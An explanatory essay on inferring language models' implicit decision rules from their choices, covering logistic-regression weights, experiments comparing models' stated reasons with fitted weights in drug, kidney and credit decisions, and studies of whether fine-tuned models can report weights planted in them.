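# Inferring the Unstated Assumptions and Decision Rules of Large Language Models from Their Choices

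## How choices can reveal a model's assumptions and decision rules

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, many of which end in a choice, such as recommending one of two drugs, ranking job applicants or booking a ticket. People who rely on these choices have good reason to want to know what influences them. They can ask the model, which will usually answer fluently. They can also change one piece of the model's input at a time, record its choices, and infer from the pattern what influenced them. Economists have drawn this kind of inference from shoppers' purchases since the 1930s, and psychologists have compared the patterns in people's judgements with the reasons people give for them. Researchers now use both methods to study language models.

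### Two rules that fit the same bookings

Suppose an office uses an assistant built on a language model to book train tickets. Over several months it makes two hundred bookings, each time choosing the cheaper of two trains. When the office manager asks why, it answers that it picked the lower fare. But the booking site sorts its results by price, so the cheaper train was also always first in the list. Every booking therefore fits both "take the cheaper train" and "take the first train in the list". More bookings on the same site would not show which rule the assistant follows, but reversing the order of the list would. With the more expensive train listed first, the assistant would still book the cheaper one if it was choosing by price, but would book the more expensive one if it was choosing by position.

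Both are candidate decision rules. A decision rule is a regular relation between a model's input and its choices. The term describes only behaviour, so an assistant can follow the first-in-the-list rule without containing anything like an instruction to pick the first item. The same caution applies to people. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the protocol for a study of doctors' treatment decisions, notes that a simple statistical model can accurately predict a physician's judgements without necessarily showing what the physician was thinking.

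An implicit assumption is an unstated premise that a choice depends on, whether about the world, other people or the task. An assistant that does choose by price may be assuming that both tickets are refundable, or that nobody on the trip has a meeting at nine. A researcher can test for an assumption by adding a line to the prompt that contradicts it. If the choice depended on the assumption, it should change. Two prompts that differ in one feature, such as this added line, make up a paired edit. The original and reversed lists of trains are another example.

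The manager's question produced a stated reason, which is whatever the model says drove its choice, in its answer or when someone asks. A revealed preference is a ranking or trade-off that an observer infers from the model's choices. If the assistant will pay up to fifteen pounds more for a train that arrives an hour earlier, an observer can infer that it values an hour at about fifteen pounds, whatever it says about the value of time.

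The difference between the two booking rules matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If the site started sorting its results by departure time, an assistant that chooses by price would book as before, but one that chooses by position would start buying the earliest train of the day at any fare. The manager could not have predicted this from its two hundred good bookings. Good choices alone do not show that a model follows a good rule, because two rules can agree on every tested case and differ on a new one. Researchers often check an inferred rule by testing whether it predicts choices they kept out of the analysis, but this cannot distinguish the two rules if those choices come from the same price-sorted site, where both rules predict every choice.

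Real models change their choices when the setting changes. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models from early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general questions about principles. They then gave the models forced choices, in which a model must pick one of a few given options, set in concrete scenes. Small changes in context often changed which option a model picked. Between the general questions and the scenes, the share of answers in line with a given principle shifted by an average of about 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini.

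Some of that shift comes from the questions. One general question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. The matching scene has a nurse walk into a room and offers only "she" or "he", so a model that avoids stereotypes has no neutral option. Another pair asks whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then whether a car should swerve into two people to save five. A model that accepts the first may reject the second without having dropped its principle. The experiment is better evidence that choices depend on context than that models violate their stated principles.

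### What a fitted weight means

Most choices depend on several things at once, and a model given the same question twice may answer differently. Researchers therefore write decision rules as probabilities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a standard form, logistic regression, for models choosing between two options, A and B:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \cdots + \beta_k d_k)}}$$

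Each $d$ is the difference between A and B on one attribute. Freedman and Toni code low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, so each difference runs from −2 to 2 and is positive when A is better. Each $\beta$ is a weight, estimated from many choices, that measures how strongly that attribute affects the choice. The term $\beta_0$ measures any lean towards option A that is unrelated to the attributes. When the weighted sum is zero, the model is equally likely to choose either option.

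A weight is how much one step of advantage on an attribute shifts the odds of choosing A, all else equal. A weight of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 with each step, so the first step raises an even chance to 73 per cent and the second raises it to 88 per cent. An attribute with a weight of zero makes no difference, and a negative weight means an advantage counts against the option.

The formula shows why the train bookings cannot separate the effect of price from that of position. If the first train in the list, A, is always ten pounds cheaper, which counts as one step, then $d$ equals 1 in every booking, and the choices depend only on the sum of the price weight and the lean towards the first item. A price weight of 4 with no lean gives a 98 per cent chance of booking the first train, and so does a lean of 4 with no price weight. More bookings with the trains in this order cannot distinguish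 the two assistants, but reversing the order can. When the more expensive train is listed first, the assistant that goes by price books it 2 per cent of the time, while the one that goes by position still books it 98 per cent of the time. A third assistant might use both price and position, with a value of 2 for each. It also has a 98 per cent chance of booking the first train in the original order, but with the order reversed it books the more expensive train half the time.

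In Freedman and Toni's experiment, each option in a pair appears equally often as A and as B, so a bias towards A shows up in $\beta_0$ and isn't mistaken for a preference for some attribute.

A fitted weight covers only what varied in the experiment. If every ticket is refundable, the choices can't show how much refundability would matter. The weight's size also depends on the unit, because a weight per ten pounds is ten times a weight per pound. And because the formula adds attributes up, it poorly describes a rule like "take the cheaper train unless it arrives after nine". Freedman and Toni accordingly treat their fitted model as "an operational reconstruction" of how the choices are structured, not as direct access to the truth about them.

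### Beliefs, values and surface features

Even if the reversed lists show that price affects the assistant's choice, they don't show why. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the economist's usual account, in which physical constraints, beliefs and preferences determine choice. When a language model picks from a fixed menu, the constraints are mostly the menu itself. Its choice can depend on its beliefs and values, but also on noise or surface features such as the order of the options, which the economist's list leaves out.

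A false belief, a value or a simple position rule could each explain the assistant's two hundred bookings of the cheaper train. The assistant may assume the two trains are equally fast, when the cheaper one takes an hour longer. It may have the times right and value the saving more than the hour. Or it may choose whichever train is listed first. An engineer who wants to change the behaviour needs to know which explanation is right, because better timetable data would correct only the false belief, and shuffling the list would help only if the assistant chooses by position.

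Beliefs and values are especially hard to distinguish, because a change in one can hide a change in the other. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a person who sees a coin land heads six times in a row, then arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, the same person makes the opposite arrangement. The person may prefer blueberries and believe the gambler's fallacy, which is the mistaken idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Or the person may simply enjoy betting that a streak will end, in which case the choices carry no information about which fruit they prefer. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so what it shows about the person's preferences depends on their unobserved belief about the coin. A later mathematical proof shows that, in general, behaviour alone does not determine an agent's preferences.

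Some philosophers of economics would drop the idea of revealed preference for this reason. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called the notion unclear and argued that economists should abandon it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, opposes reviving a strong version of the theory, on which preferences are only patterns in choice behaviour, and lists the argument from belief among the common objections to it. That objection is serious for anyone who equates preferences with patterns of choice, but much less serious for a researcher who infers a trade-off from choices, states which beliefs the inference assumes, and then varies the information to test those assumptions.

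### What people report about their own choices

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that person better or worse off. His method needed no testimony from the consumer. Psychologists later gave a separate reason to be careful with testimony.

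*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study very similar to the train example. Interviewers posing as survey-takers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, people made the opposite mistake. A power saw ran in the hallway while they watched a short film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them reported that it had lowered at least one.

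Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked what caused their behavior often do not look inward. They report a plausible cause, and they are right when it happens to be the real one. If something similar holds for the booking assistant, we should expect it to say "I picked the lower fare" whether price or position drove the bookings, because people normally cite fares when they explain their choice of train. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, can also omit a factor that influenced the answer.

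The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is about the process. That argument may defend human introspection, but it does little to help the office manager, who wants to know the cause.

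Other psychologists had experts judge a long series of cases, fitted weights to the judgements, and compared these with the weights the experts said they had used. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, proposed modelling investment experts' judgements in a similar way. In 1995 Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, reported on British family doctors deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts. Of 34 doctors, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a statistically significant weight for only 7 of the 33 whose judgements could be analysed. Some of the others may have given it a weight too small to reach significance in 130 cases. Doctors were usually right when they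 said they had ignored a fact, but less reliable when they said they had used one.

More recent work has found that people can report their own decision rules fairly accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then asked how much each attribute had counted. The weights people reported correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the person did, so the choosers were probably doing more than inferring the weights from their own choices. The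 choosers had some help, because the instructions told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

Morris and colleagues also think that the older studies misjudged people by fitting the wrong kind of rule. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but only 40 per cent of the new participants did. The rest used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, add that the early experiments often demanded more than a hundred judgements from each person, enough to tire people and push them towards shortcuts they might not otherwise take. A language model that is given each question in a fresh conversation does not get tired, but researchers can still fit the wrong kind of rule to its choices. When a model's stated reason disagrees with its fitted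 weights, the stated reason may be wrong, or the researcher may have fitted a weighted sum to choices made in some other way.

### Choices and internal activations

Researchers with access to a language model can also record its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can look for patterns in these numbers that track the fare or the order in which the options are listed, and alter the numbers to see whether the booking changes. No shopper or doctor can provide this kind of evidence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that this makes a model's preferences easier to inspect than a person's. Probing choices, by contrast, means changing the prompt and observing the answer without examining the computation in between.

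Researchers can also measure a model's choice from the scores it computes before answering. Before a model produces the next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every possible token a score called a logit. When the whole answer is one token, "A" or "B", the gap between the two scores equals the logarithm of the odds of A over B under ordinary random sampling. The weighted sum in the logistic formula predicts this same quantity, so a single query can replace many repeated ones. A large gap shows that the assistant strongly favours the first train, but not whether the fare or the position caused that preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* likens these one-token answers to fast, associative human judgement, so weights estimated from them may not hold when the same model reasons at length before it answers.

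Activations alone also would not show whether the assistant chose a train for its fare or its position in the list, because the assistant could register both and use only one. Swapping the order of the two trains would show which it used. This test requires only the ability to send the assistant a prompt, which is all the access most outside researchers have to commercial models.

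## Weights fitted to drug choices compared with the reasons models give

In a June 2026 experiment, Freedman and Toni asked language models to choose between two drugs and name the attribute that mattered most. They then compared that attribute with weights fitted to the same model's choices on other pairs. The weights predicted about four in five new choices, but the models named the attribute the weights indicated only about three times in five.

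### Pairs with no obvious winner

Each drug is rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence (how well patients stick to the treatment) and durability. Every pair involves a trade-off, because each drug beats the other on at least one attribute. Freedman and Toni tell the model to choose the drug that best improves a patient's outcome over five years, and to reply in one short line such as "B. Safety." They also recast the same pairs as public policies and as software, with attributes such as compliance and reliability. They left the goals open to interpretation so that no pair would have a single correct answer.

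They used 400 pairs to fit the weights and 100 others to test them. Each pair became four prompts, which combined two attribute orders with both ways of labelling the drugs A and B. Swapping the labels offsets any preference for the drug labelled A, and changing the order guards against a tendency to choose by whichever attribute comes first. Each model answered each prompt three times, which gives 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing in every theme and model setting.

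The study used eight model settings, running GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B each with and without "thinking", meaning reasoning before the answer. This contrast is not clean for three of the models, because the two GPT-5 models were only switched between OpenAI's "minimal" and "low" reasoning effort, and the two Ministral settings used different versions of the model.

Two control versions of the drug task replaced durability with an attribute irrelevant to patients, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. A model that named attributes at random would name the irrelevant one about a quarter of the time. The models named it in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of answers, and the fitted weights made it the main influence in only 1 to 2 per cent. So the models were responding to the meaning of the attributes, and the fitting produced little spurious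 influence.

### From answers to weights

For each prompt, Freedman and Toni counted how many times out of three the model chose A. They then used logistic regression to find the weights on the attribute differences that make these counts most probable, fitting each theme and model setting separately.

Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers. Suppose the fitted weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for adherence, and the model has no lean towards either label. Drug A is one step better than B on efficacy, two steps worse on safety and one step better on adherence. The drugs are equal on durability, so it drops out. The weighted sum is

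$$1.0 \times (+1) + 0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times (+1) = -0.4$$

and the logistic formula turns −0.4 into a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.4})$, or about 40 per cent, that the model chooses A. The fitted rule therefore predicts B.

Each product in the sum is one attribute's contribution. Freedman and Toni define the driver as the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice. Here only safety, at −1.6, favours B, so safety is the driver. Efficacy has the largest weight but isn't the driver, because A is one step better on efficacy and its contribution therefore favours A. A model can give efficacy the most weight overall and still make this choice because of safety, so the comparison with its stated reasons has to be made case by case.

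### How often the reasons matched

The fitted rule predicted 80.4 per cent of the model's choices on the test pairs. Much of that accuracy comes from knowing the weights, since adding up each drug's advantages with every attribute counted equally predicted 69.2 per cent, and picking the drug that is better on more attributes predicted 63.4 per cent.

The attribute that the model named matched the driver 61.0 per cent of the time. The rate was highest for policies (69.7 per cent) and lower for drugs (57.4) and software (55.9). Freedman and Toni also showed each pair to the same model again in a fresh conversation and had it score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver only slightly more often, 61.3 per cent of the time.

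The 61 per cent figure understates how well the models' reasons match their choices, because the comparison takes the driver from the choice the rule predicts, even when the model chose the other option. In the example above, the model should choose A about four times in ten. When it does, efficacy would be the correct reason to name, but the comparison would count it as a mismatch with safety. The rule mispredicted 19.6 per cent of choices. If models always name an attribute on which their chosen option is better, all their answers for those choices count as mismatches, and the match rate among the remaining answers is about 76 per cent. However, the match rate expected by chance is also higher than one in four, because at most three attributes can favour the chosen option, and sometimes only one does.

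Taking the driver from the model's actual choice removes this problem, but many mismatches remain. Freedman and Toni took this approach in a further test, where GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, both without thinking, chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. The plans had six attributes. The fitted weights predicted 84.7 and 89.0 per cent of the choices, respectively, but the attribute the model named matched the driver in only 64.4 and 56.0 per cent of answers. Six attributes leave more room for error than four.

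Random variation between answers doesn't explain the gap either. Each test pair had twelve answers per model setting, three for each of four prompts. When Freedman and Toni took the most common choice among the twelve, the rule's success rose to 87.0 per cent, but the attribute named most often still matched the driver only 57.2 per cent of the time.

Thinking mostly improved the stated reasons. The table averages the figures over the three themes.

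| Model | Choices predicted, without thinking | Choices predicted, with thinking | Attribute matched, without thinking | Attribute matched, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

For the first three models, thinking raised the match between stated reasons and fitted drivers in every theme but made choices slightly harder to predict. With thinking, Ministral's match fell and its choices also became harder to predict. The weights predicted only about two-thirds of those choices, so the fitted driver is a poorer guide to what influenced that model.

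### Removing the attribute that a model named

When a model's stated reason is safety but the largest fitted weight is on efficacy, the weights could be wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this by neutralising one attribute in each pair of profiles, either removing it from both or setting it to medium for both, so that it could not favour either option. Neutralising an attribute that influenced the choice should change the choice more often than neutralising one that did not.

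They did this in three settings: GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software, all without thinking. In 314 cases, the attribute the model named differed from the driver, which they now identified from the model's actual choice. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of these cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent. Setting the attribute to medium instead of removing it changed the choice in 59.6 per cent of cases for the driver and 30.6 per cent for the named attribute.

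Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Across all settings in the main experiment, two answers to the same underlying pair gave different choices 27 per cent of the time, with no change to any attribute's level. The gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone, and it is large. When the stated reasons and the fitted weights disagreed, the weights usually predicted better what would change the model's choice. But the test covers only three of the 24 combinations of theme and model setting, and none with thinking.

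### Near-ties, other rules and larger models

A model that names the second-largest influence on its choice has hardly made a mistake if the top two are almost equal. Freedman and Toni therefore sorted answers by the gap between the two largest contributions to the model's actual choice. The attribute the model named differed from the one that contributed most in 42.0 per cent of answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0 per cent in the quarter with the largest. Near-ties thus account for a good part of the disagreement, and models usually name the main attribute when it clearly dominates. Their reasons are least reliable when the top two contributions are close, which may be when a person checking the decision most wants to know what tipped it.

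Another worry is that the models don't add up weighted attributes at all. A weighted sum can still reproduce some simple alternatives. For example, a model might always choose by efficacy and use the remaining attributes, in order, only to break ties. Weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 produce the same choices, because one step on efficacy adds 27, while two steps on each of the other three can subtract at most 26. Rules with exceptions, such as "go by efficacy unless safety is low", remain a problem.

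Freedman and Toni therefore fitted two more flexible rules. One gives a two-step difference its own weight instead of double the weight of a single step. The other estimates a separate probability for each combination of differences, so it could in principle capture any such exception. Both predicted choices about as well as the original, at 80.5 and 80.6 per cent, and the match with the named attribute barely changed, at 60.9 and 60.5 per cent. This is reassuring, but the second check is weaker than it seems because there are 464 possible combinations of differences that contain a trade-off and only 400 pairs to learn from. Many combinations therefore have little or no data, and for those the estimate falls back on a weighted sum.

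Nobody knows the true weights in this experiment, so the fitted ones can only be tested indirectly. Other researchers have avoided this problem by training models to use known weights.

Measurement can also go wrong when researchers and choosers understand an attribute differently. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in chatbot answers with the ratings they gave. People who prioritised an attribute favoured answers from models that others saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Whether stated priorities matched ratings therefore depended on how the attribute was measured. The drug experiment largely avoids this problem because its prompts state the level of every attribute.

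The most obvious limits are that the models are small and the choices are invented, but larger models seem to have the same problem. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (*Necessary or Sufficient?*, 2026) tested eight settings of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models matched 100 invented clients, each described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisers, and listed the three facts that had influenced them most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time and counted how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6 per cent of answers, some unlisted fact had more effect than the weakest of the three listed ones. When the models rated the risk of prompts instead, the figure was 25.8 per cent.

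That comparison is severe because it sets the strongest of 15 unlisted facts against the weakest of three listed ones. With only three trials behind each score, some unlisted facts would come out ahead by luck. Comparing results across levels of reasoning is more informative, because the scoring stays the same. Pawar and colleagues also tested whether keeping one fact and blanking out the other 17 would preserve the recommendation. By this test, GPT-5.4 left out a fact stronger than one it listed in 76 per cent of answers without reasoning and in 40 per cent at high reasoning effort. This fits the improvement Freedman and Toni saw in most of their models when thinking was on.

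*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) fitted weights to models' decisions about real records rather than invented choices. Five models judged applicants in a dataset of German consumer credit decisions. Given one applicant whom a model rated a good risk and one whom it rated a bad risk, the fitted rule ranked the first higher 91 to 94 per cent of the time. Models with similar accuracy had different rules. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent, yet they agreed with the bank's records 52.5 and 48.3 per cent of the time, respectively. The paper did not compare these rules with the models' stated reasons, so its results support only the claim that simple weights can predict choices outside made-up tasks.

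### Superficial belief

Freedman and Toni call their findings evidence of "superficial belief", meaning that the models choose as if they had priorities among the attributes but can only partly describe those priorities. The word "superficial" comes from a view of belief that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends, and it isn't meant as an insult.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends on how they are disposed to act, feel and think, not on the internal mechanisms that produce those dispositions. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. To believe this is to be inclined to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, recoil on seeing them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. He compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which a person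 has if they reliably act and feel like an extravert, whatever their brain is like.

Schwitzgebel's own view of belief includes conscious experience, so he introduces a separate term, belief*, for the same pattern without conscious experience. A language model would have a belief* if it consistently gave the same answer when asked, used that answer on other questions where it was relevant, rarely contradicted it and didn't change it without new evidence. In March 2025 he thought that models did well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but generally fell short. ChatGPT 4.5, for example, would sometimes rate waffles above eggs and sometimes eggs above waffles.

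By this standard, the drug choices are partial evidence of belief. The models respond to similar differences in similar ways, and the pattern carries over to new pairs. But Schwitzgebel counts what a believer says as part of the belief, so a model that chooses by safety and gives efficacy as its reason is an in-between case. We need not suppose that it has a real belief about safety hidden behind a false report. Freedman and Toni accordingly claim only a weak form of belief, limited to the kind of decision they tested.

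Even that claim conflates believing that safety matters with knowing that safety decided a particular choice. A doctor may firmly believe that safety matters and still be wrong about what decided a close case, so naming the wrong deciding factor is better evidence of poor self-knowledge than of a missing belief.

As with the train bookings, the weights can't distinguish a model's beliefs from its values. A heavy weight on safety may reflect an implicit assumption that unsafe drugs do the most damage to the patient's five-year outcome, or a stronger aversion to causing harm than to leaving a disease untreated.

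### Who gets the kidney

Fitted weights can also show whether a model makes trade-offs as people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State, compared how models and people chose between the same pairs of patients when only one kidney was available. It worked out priorities from which patients were chosen, rather than by fitting a logistic regression. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Penn State's own account, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), the human answers came from earlier studies whose participants had no specified medical training.

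When patients differed only in age or in how much they drank, the models nearly always agreed with most people, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependents, but the models were less consistent on this. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models agreed with most people when nothing else differed, but not when age and drinking differed too.

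People and models differed more clearly when attributes conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people and each model compared eight patients in every possible pairing. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models never traded one attribute against another. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and might pass over a younger patient who both drank heavily and had had cancer.

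In another set of cases, chosen because people disagree about them, the models put more weight than people did on the years of life a transplant would add and on how many hours the patient could work afterwards, and less on time spent on the waiting list and on obesity. People were also willing to let child dependents or drinking habits outweigh a record of serious crimes, but the models often did not.

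These priorities partly depended on whether the models could see their earlier questions and answers. They normally could, as human participants would remember theirs. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped putting drinking before age and put age strictly first.

The researchers also let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used the coin across most of the pairs, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still far less often than people. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. In Fetzer's account, Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome. If so, the models' decisiveness may reflect a lack of this reluctance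 more than how close they find the choice.

When a coin flip was not an option, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3 per cent of answers, and the models did so in 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. But the human figure pools many people who disagree, while each model's figure comes from asking one model repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital using a single model would get that model's answer every time. That is a fair point about losing the range of human opinion, but it doesn't show that any one person was less decided than a model.

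Training on human decisions made models flip a coin more, but often in cases where people had not. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions in which 132 people either picked a patient or flipped a coin. None of the four models had expressed indecision before training. Afterwards, more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

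## How well models report weights they were trained to use

Freedman and Toni found that models named the attribute indicated by the fitted weights only 61 per cent of the time, but errors in those weights could explain some of the mismatches. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reduced this uncertainty by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose according to random weights that the researchers had set. They then asked each model what weights it was using. The answers were much better than guesses, but still had large errors.

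### Planting the weights

Plunkett and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a set of examples. They set up 100 kinds of choice, each on behalf of a different character, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor between refrigerators. Within each kind of choice, the two options always differ on the same five attributes, which for the condos include floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each character's five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

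The researchers put the attributes on a common scale and had each character choose the option with the higher weighted sum. They fine-tuned both models on 50 such choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The examples contained the options and the choice, but never the weights.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers gave each model 50 new pairs per character and fitted weights to its choices by logistic regression. The fitted weights correlated with those the models were trained to use at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

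They collected the self-reports separately. For each character, they showed the model ten pairs, told it to state how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving its decision, and averaged the ten answers. They asked each question in a new conversation so that the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

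### What a correlation of 0.54 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.54 squares to 0.29, so its reports left about 71 per cent of the variance in its weights unaccounted for. GPT-4o-mini's reports left 75 per cent unaccounted for.

If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, guessing zero every time gives a typical error of about 58 points, which is their standard deviation. Using reports that correlate with the weights at 0.54 would reduce that error only to about 49 points. An engineer who asked GPT-4o how much weight it gave to ceiling height would therefore learn only a little about the actual weight.

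Some of the error comes from the fitted weights, which are estimated from only 50 choices per character. To estimate how much, suppose GPT-4o had learned the planted weights perfectly, and the fitted weights correlated with them at 0.84 instead of 1 only because of noise in the fitting. A perfectly accurate report would then also correlate with the fitted weights at about 0.84. Correcting for this much noise raises GPT-4o's score from 0.54 to about 0.64, which still leaves 59 per cent of the variance unaccounted for, so most of the shortfall comes from the reports.

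### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on examples of correct reports. They used one example for each of 50 characters, tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and repeated the process. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, which leaves about 45 per cent of the variance unexplained. In one of the studies by Morris and colleagues, people reporting how they had chosen between homes reached 0.80 without practice on correct answers.

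The improvement carried over to preferences that the researchers had not planted. They asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose, and fitted weights to those choices. Training on reports of planted weights raised the correlation between reported and fitted weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful because engineers usually want to know about preferences that nobody planted.

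It is also harder to interpret, because general knowledge is a good guide to preferences that nobody has randomised. If most people like cheap cereal, a model can use that fact both to choose a cereal and to report its preferences. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. The prompt asked how "heavily" they had weighted each attribute, but didn't explain what a negative number meant. A model that strongly preferred low prices might have reported a weight of 90 for price before the training and −90 afterwards, even if it had learned nothing more about its own choices. Plunkett and colleagues also did not test whether the training helps models to report anything other than attribute weights.

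### Introspection or a stored description

Because the planted weights were random, a model with no access to what drives its choices would be unlikely to report them correctly by guessing from general knowledge of what people like. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. A model also could not repeat a statement of the weights from its training text, because the researchers had invented the weights and left them out of the examples.

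The design does not exclude a subtler kind of memory. Training on Macbeth's choices may teach a model to pick condos with low ceilings and, separately, to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The report would be true but would not depend on whatever drives the choice. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025), by two of the same researchers, calls this "causal bypassing". It matters for safety because a stored description may be wrong in situations the training did not cover. A report that depends on the process behind the choice is more likely to stay accurate when that process changes. Plunkett and colleagues call their questions "introspection prompts" but take no position on whether the models introspect.

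Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. According to *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Comsa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that the model's reports must also be more reliable than anything a third party could achieve with the same amount of computation or less.

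Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a still stricter standard, requiring evidence that the model represents its own processing as such and is not merely affected by it. They argue that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity passes a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring anything in their sense. They call the planted-weights study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but say it does not test whether the model meets this standard. They also note that an outsider who can sample many of the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the study's researchers did. The model therefore has an advantage only over someone who sees a single prompt.

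Someone who relies on a model's reports doesn't need the strictest of these definitions, but they do need to know whether the report and the choice have a common source. If the sources differ, one can change without the other.

### Accurate reports can come long after the choices

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for such a source in newer models whose internal workings they could examine. They repeated the experiment with five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Models of every size learned to choose by the planted weights, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them.

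In a further run, the researchers trained the largest model only on choices, and its reports became accurate well after its choices did. Early in training, its choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Three times as far into training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model's final score for reports is higher than GPT-4o's, even after GPT-4o's training on reports, but the two studies aren't strictly comparable because Atkinson and colleagues averaged correlations across characters, while the earlier study pooled all the attributes.

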